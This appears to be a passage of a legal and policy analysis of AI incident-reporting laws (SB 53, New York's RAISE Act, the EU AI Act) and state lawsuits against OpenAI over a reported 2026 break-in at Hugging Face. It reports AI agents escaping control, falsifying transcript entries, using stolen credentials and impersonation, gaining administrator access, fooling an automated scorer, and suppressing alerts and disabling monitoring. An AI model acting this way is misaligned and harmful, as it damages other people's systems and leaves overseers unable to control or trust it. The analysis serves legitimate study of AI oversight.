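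Unlike the loss-of-control trigger, the deception trigger depends on what the model was trying to do, because of the words "to subvert". A model that writes a false log entry because of a software bug has not used a deceptive technique to subvert anything. The developer has to decide whether the model was trying to get past the monitoring, which is close to the second part of an own-intent claim, but does not have to show that the tendency was lasting.

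SB 53 does not specify how sure the developer must be. A developer that wanted more time could argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until it finished its own investigation. If a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue fails to report, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general can also sue over misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An exception, which concerns the company's state of mind and not the model's, covers statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

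The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it did not meet the loss-of-control trigger. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the break-in and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, thinks that was a mistake. The deception trigger arguably applied, since agents falsified entries in their transcripts during a test of hacking, not of deceiving monitors. But the falsifications investigators found were small and obvious, and OpenAI could deny that they showed an increased risk of catastrophe.

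Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a broader trigger for reporting. Developers would have had to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. A developer could have established the autonomous behavior from its records, without determining the model's motive.

OpenAI, too, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quotes the company's request that the framework "be amended to expand safeguards".

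### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which borrowed SB 1047's wording about autonomous behavior. The bill would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident after learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it had occurred. Reasonable belief is a low standard, and an alert that an agent was on the internet when it was not supposed to be might meet it before anyone had read the agent's transcript.

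Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. In her announcement, she described the reporting deadline as 72 hours from "determining that an incident occurred", which could be much later than when a developer first reasonably believes one did. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so New York could not have used it against OpenAI in July.

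Illinois has also enacted a law on incident reporting by developers of the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The European Union's incident duties

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (the most capable ones) to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The definition concerns only the outcome. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

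A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, specifies how companies can comply. It gives them five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another computer. A company should report if it has established, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model led to the breach.

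| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to people |
| RAISE Act | The developer determines that an incident occurred | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |

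Under the code, developers should also consider a model's tendencies when they assess its risks in advance. The tendencies it lists include "lawlessness", meaning a disregard for legal duties that a person in the same position would have. A developer might therefore need to study much the same disposition that an own-intent claim alleges, but to reduce a risk rather than to prove the disposition in court.

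The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the developer broke the rules "intentionally or negligently", so here too the fault that matters is the company's. It is doubtful whether the duties covered most of the Hugging Face attack, because the Act generally excludes testing and development before a model goes on the market, and most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

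### Demanding evidence

In August, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 29, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court held that such a subpoena needs only to be reasonably specific and relevant to an inquiry the agency has authority to make. Bonta did not have to show that anyone had broken the law or that an AI had intended to.

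Alabama has also issued a subpoena, and 15 states have sent a letter demanding that OpenAI preserve evidence, though not that it hand any over. Sending a preservation letter requires even less proof than issuing a subpoena, because anyone who expects a lawsuit can send one. The letter makes it harder for OpenAI to claim later that it deleted records innocently. In federal court, the harshest penalties for losing electronic evidence require proof that a party intended to deprive the other side of it.

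The model itself is part of the evidence, so a state should also ask OpenAI to keep a usable copy of the encrypted main model for later reruns.

Low thresholds make sense at this stage because a needless inquiry does much less harm than a wrongful penalty. If missing a real danger would be nine times as bad as investigating a false alarm, an investigation is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 10%.

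### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, naming its nonprofit foundation and its for-profit company. The state brings one claim under California's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. It doesn't have to prove a knowing break-in for either claim, as it would for the main offenses in the state's anti-hacking statute.

In California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Bonta dismisses "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok". The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards during testing and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

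The state also alleges that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". This is consistent with the claim that the attack was foreseeable, because only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable.

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. By the state's count, OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 incidents (Rijo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*). The state alleges that agents attacked databases of widely used code, informational websites and foreign government databases of health information, and that they gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. It also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

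Bonta rejected "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" at a press conference (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI also pointed to its published reports, its notices to affected organizations and its stronger safeguards, and said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

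Pointing to other companies' problems would be a weak defense, since a whole industry can be careless. But if no laboratory can reliably contain its agents, OpenAI could argue that its testing was no more unfair than anyone else's. The state has not yet proved any of its allegations.

### What the unfair-competition claim requires

The Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a LessWrong user's post, summarizes how the complaint applies these terms. The complaint alleges that the public nuisance is the unlawful practice. The alleged unfair practices include developing highly capable models without matching safeguards. The alleged fraudulent practices include OpenAI's statements about safety and its agents' use of impersonation and stolen or falsified credentials to enter other people's systems.

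The state does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to harm or deceive anyone. In *Cortez v. Purolator* (2000), California's Supreme Court described liability under this law as strict. To prove a fraudulent practice, the state normally needs to show only that the public was likely to be deceived.

The allegation about impersonation comes closest to relying on the agents' own conduct. The state treats an agent's use of a false identity as a deceptive practice by OpenAI, much as Gervais and Nay would attribute an AI's conduct to a company. But the state does not have to show that the agent intended to deceive, so Ayres and Balkin could accept the result too. OpenAI might reply that a server that accepts a stolen password is not a member of the public. The claims about OpenAI's safety statements avoid this objection because people read those statements.

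### What the nuisance claim requires

A public nuisance interferes with the comfort, safety or property of a considerable number of people. California courts require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable. The state argues that OpenAI's agents obstructed people's use of their property and that the company's methods endanger anyone whose computer is connected to the internet.

The best precedent for the state is *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which an appeals court held paint companies responsible for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. If a court required similar knowledge here, the evidence would be the warnings OpenAI's staff received before July. The state could also argue that OpenAI is in a weaker position than a paint company because it ran the agents itself.

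Other courts have resisted using nuisance law this way. Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids in 2021, partly because it thought nuisance law should not become a general remedy for harmful products. OpenAI could argue that break-ins at particular organizations are private wrongs and the risk of future attacks is too speculative to be a nuisance.

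### The standard of proof for each remedy

California's default civil standard is a preponderance of the evidence. In *People v. First Federal Credit* (2002), an appeals court applied it to penalties under the Unfair Competition Law. A judge would decide a claim for those penalties, since the state's Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly v. Superior Court* (2020) that defendants have no right to a jury in such cases. This reduces the concern that jurors will take words like "scheming" literally.

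| Remedy | What the state must show | Standard | Role of the agents' motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injunction against unfair practices | Unfair competition that is likely to continue or recur | Preponderance | May help to predict recurrence and choose a fix |
| Abatement (removing the nuisance) | A continuing nuisance for which OpenAI is responsible | Preponderance | Same |
| Civil penalties | The number of violations | Preponderance | None directly |
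| Repayment and surrender of profits | Money or property gained through unfair practices | Preponderance | None |

If the state asked for a temporary order before trial, it would initially have to show only a reasonable probability of winning. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), if a law specifically provides for an injunction, the court then presumes that the possible harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, though the defendant can try to rebut this.

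The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on how the judge counts violations. If 80 losses of control counted as 80 violations, the maximum for two defendants would be $400,000. If each of the roughly 700 agents in the July attack counted separately, the maximum for that attack would be $3.5 million, and either sum would be trivial for OpenAI.

Misleading public statements could cost OpenAI far more than its agents' actions, and may be its largest financial risk. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over pelvic mesh implants after the trial judge counted individual marketing communications as violations. The complaint puts ChatGPT's audience at more than 900 million people a week, according to Rijo.

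A judge setting the penalty must consider the seriousness, number and persistence of the violations and the "willfulness of the defendant's misconduct". Because the defendant is OpenAI, an AI agent's determination to break in would increase the penalty only if the judge attributed it to the company. Evidence that OpenAI's managers knew of the danger could increase the penalty.

### Where the agents' motives could matter

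California courts generally refuse to issue an injunction if the wrong is unlikely to happen again. OpenAI can argue that a repeat is unlikely because it has closed the route its agents used, and because a model given the instructions and setup of its commercial products attacked outside systems far less often. The state would want evidence that the behavior came from a disposition that could reappear in other models or tests.

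The cause would also affect what the judge should order. If the main problem was the package server's connection to the internet, closing such connections might be enough. If training left the models prone to breaking rules when they were stuck, the order might need to cover training, or require outside tests before OpenAI gives a new model powerful tools. Vinyas calls California's request for an injunction somewhat underspecified. Some other states have asked for specific measures, such as a halt to developing new models until third parties have verified the safeguards.

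The third part of an own-intent claim, a lasting disposition that the system acquired in training, could become relevant after the state had established liability without it. The state would need to show only that another break-in was likely, and the 80 earlier incidents might be enough to show that, whatever caused them.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's complaint alleges OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". For the July attack, there is strong evidence that agents tried to fool an automated scorer, but weak evidence that they tried to fool people. The state can still win on this point, without proving that the agents were hiding from anyone, if OpenAI promised constant oversight and did not provide it.

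### Florida's civil suit and the other states

Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, more than a month before the break-in, mainly over ChatGPT's effects on its users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the suit names five OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's Office wants to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful" conduct. This civil suit is separate from the state's criminal inquiry.

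The ten counts have different requirements. They include negligence, gross negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Fraudulent misrepresentation depends most on a state of mind, but the relevant knowledge is still that of people at the company, not ChatGPT's.

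Florida's consumer protection law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* explains that a violation is willful if the defendant "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. A company can therefore commit a willful violation without intending to, through what most lawyers would call negligence.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states sued on October 14, in separate suits that share counsel and long identical passages. By Vinyas's account, most of the other states' suits use incidents with rogue agents mainly to argue that OpenAI misled ChatGPT's users. California instead treats the owners of the attacked systems and the public at large as the victims, and only its approach makes the escape itself the central harm.

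### Whether low thresholds punish disclosure

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on September 16, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior. The framework's title image calls it voluntary. Two months later, Bonta was using the company's disclosures against it. According to Boone, the complaint cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research on how more capable models become harder to supervise.

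Other developers might decide to look for fewer problems or describe them more vaguely, as they might with a crime of recklessness. This would be bad even for the state, since outsiders rarely notice when an agent misbehaves inside a company's own network.

If the state's figures are right, OpenAI's disclosures were incomplete. A company that could avoid a lawsuit by publishing some incidents would have a reason to choose the least embarrassing ones. Subpoenas and mandatory reports give companies less control over which incidents they disclose, and penalties for failing to report make concealment more expensive.

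In American aviation, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. A similar compromise for AI could protect a company that promptly reported a near miss, while leaving it liable for actual damage and for risks it knowingly took. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, which limits publicity but doesn't protect the company from the attorney general.

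### Whether accidents get labeled as misalignment

The label on a count of incidents can easily change. According to the complaint, OpenAI lost control of its agents 80 times, but Bonta's press release called Hugging Face "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". Rijo points out that the state describes only some of the 80 as attacks on outsiders. The rest might include anything from a serious internal break-in to an agent that reached a website because someone had misconfigured its sandbox.

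California's case does not depend on whether an AI system knowingly broke a rule or was configured wrongly, because a company can be responsible for either. But the difference matters to researchers and legislators who want to know how often AI systems knowingly break rules. If half of the 80 failures were configuration errors, better engineering might prevent that half, but changing how the models are trained would do little to reduce it.

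Short deadlines make mislabeling more likely. METR expects a full investigation of an agent's motives to take weeks or months, far longer than the 72 hours New York will allow. Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of Claude's break-ins even though it had complete access to the model. A regulator that demanded a motive within three days would often get a guess, which the company would then have a reason to defend.

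The EU code deals with this by splitting reports into stages. The first covers what is known about the harm, the events and the model involved. The company adds its analysis of the causes later and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. American states could likewise ask first what the agent did and what access it had, and avoid words like "deception" until someone has tested other explanations. California would have to change its deception trigger to do this fully, because a developer cannot apply that trigger without forming some view of what the model was trying to do.
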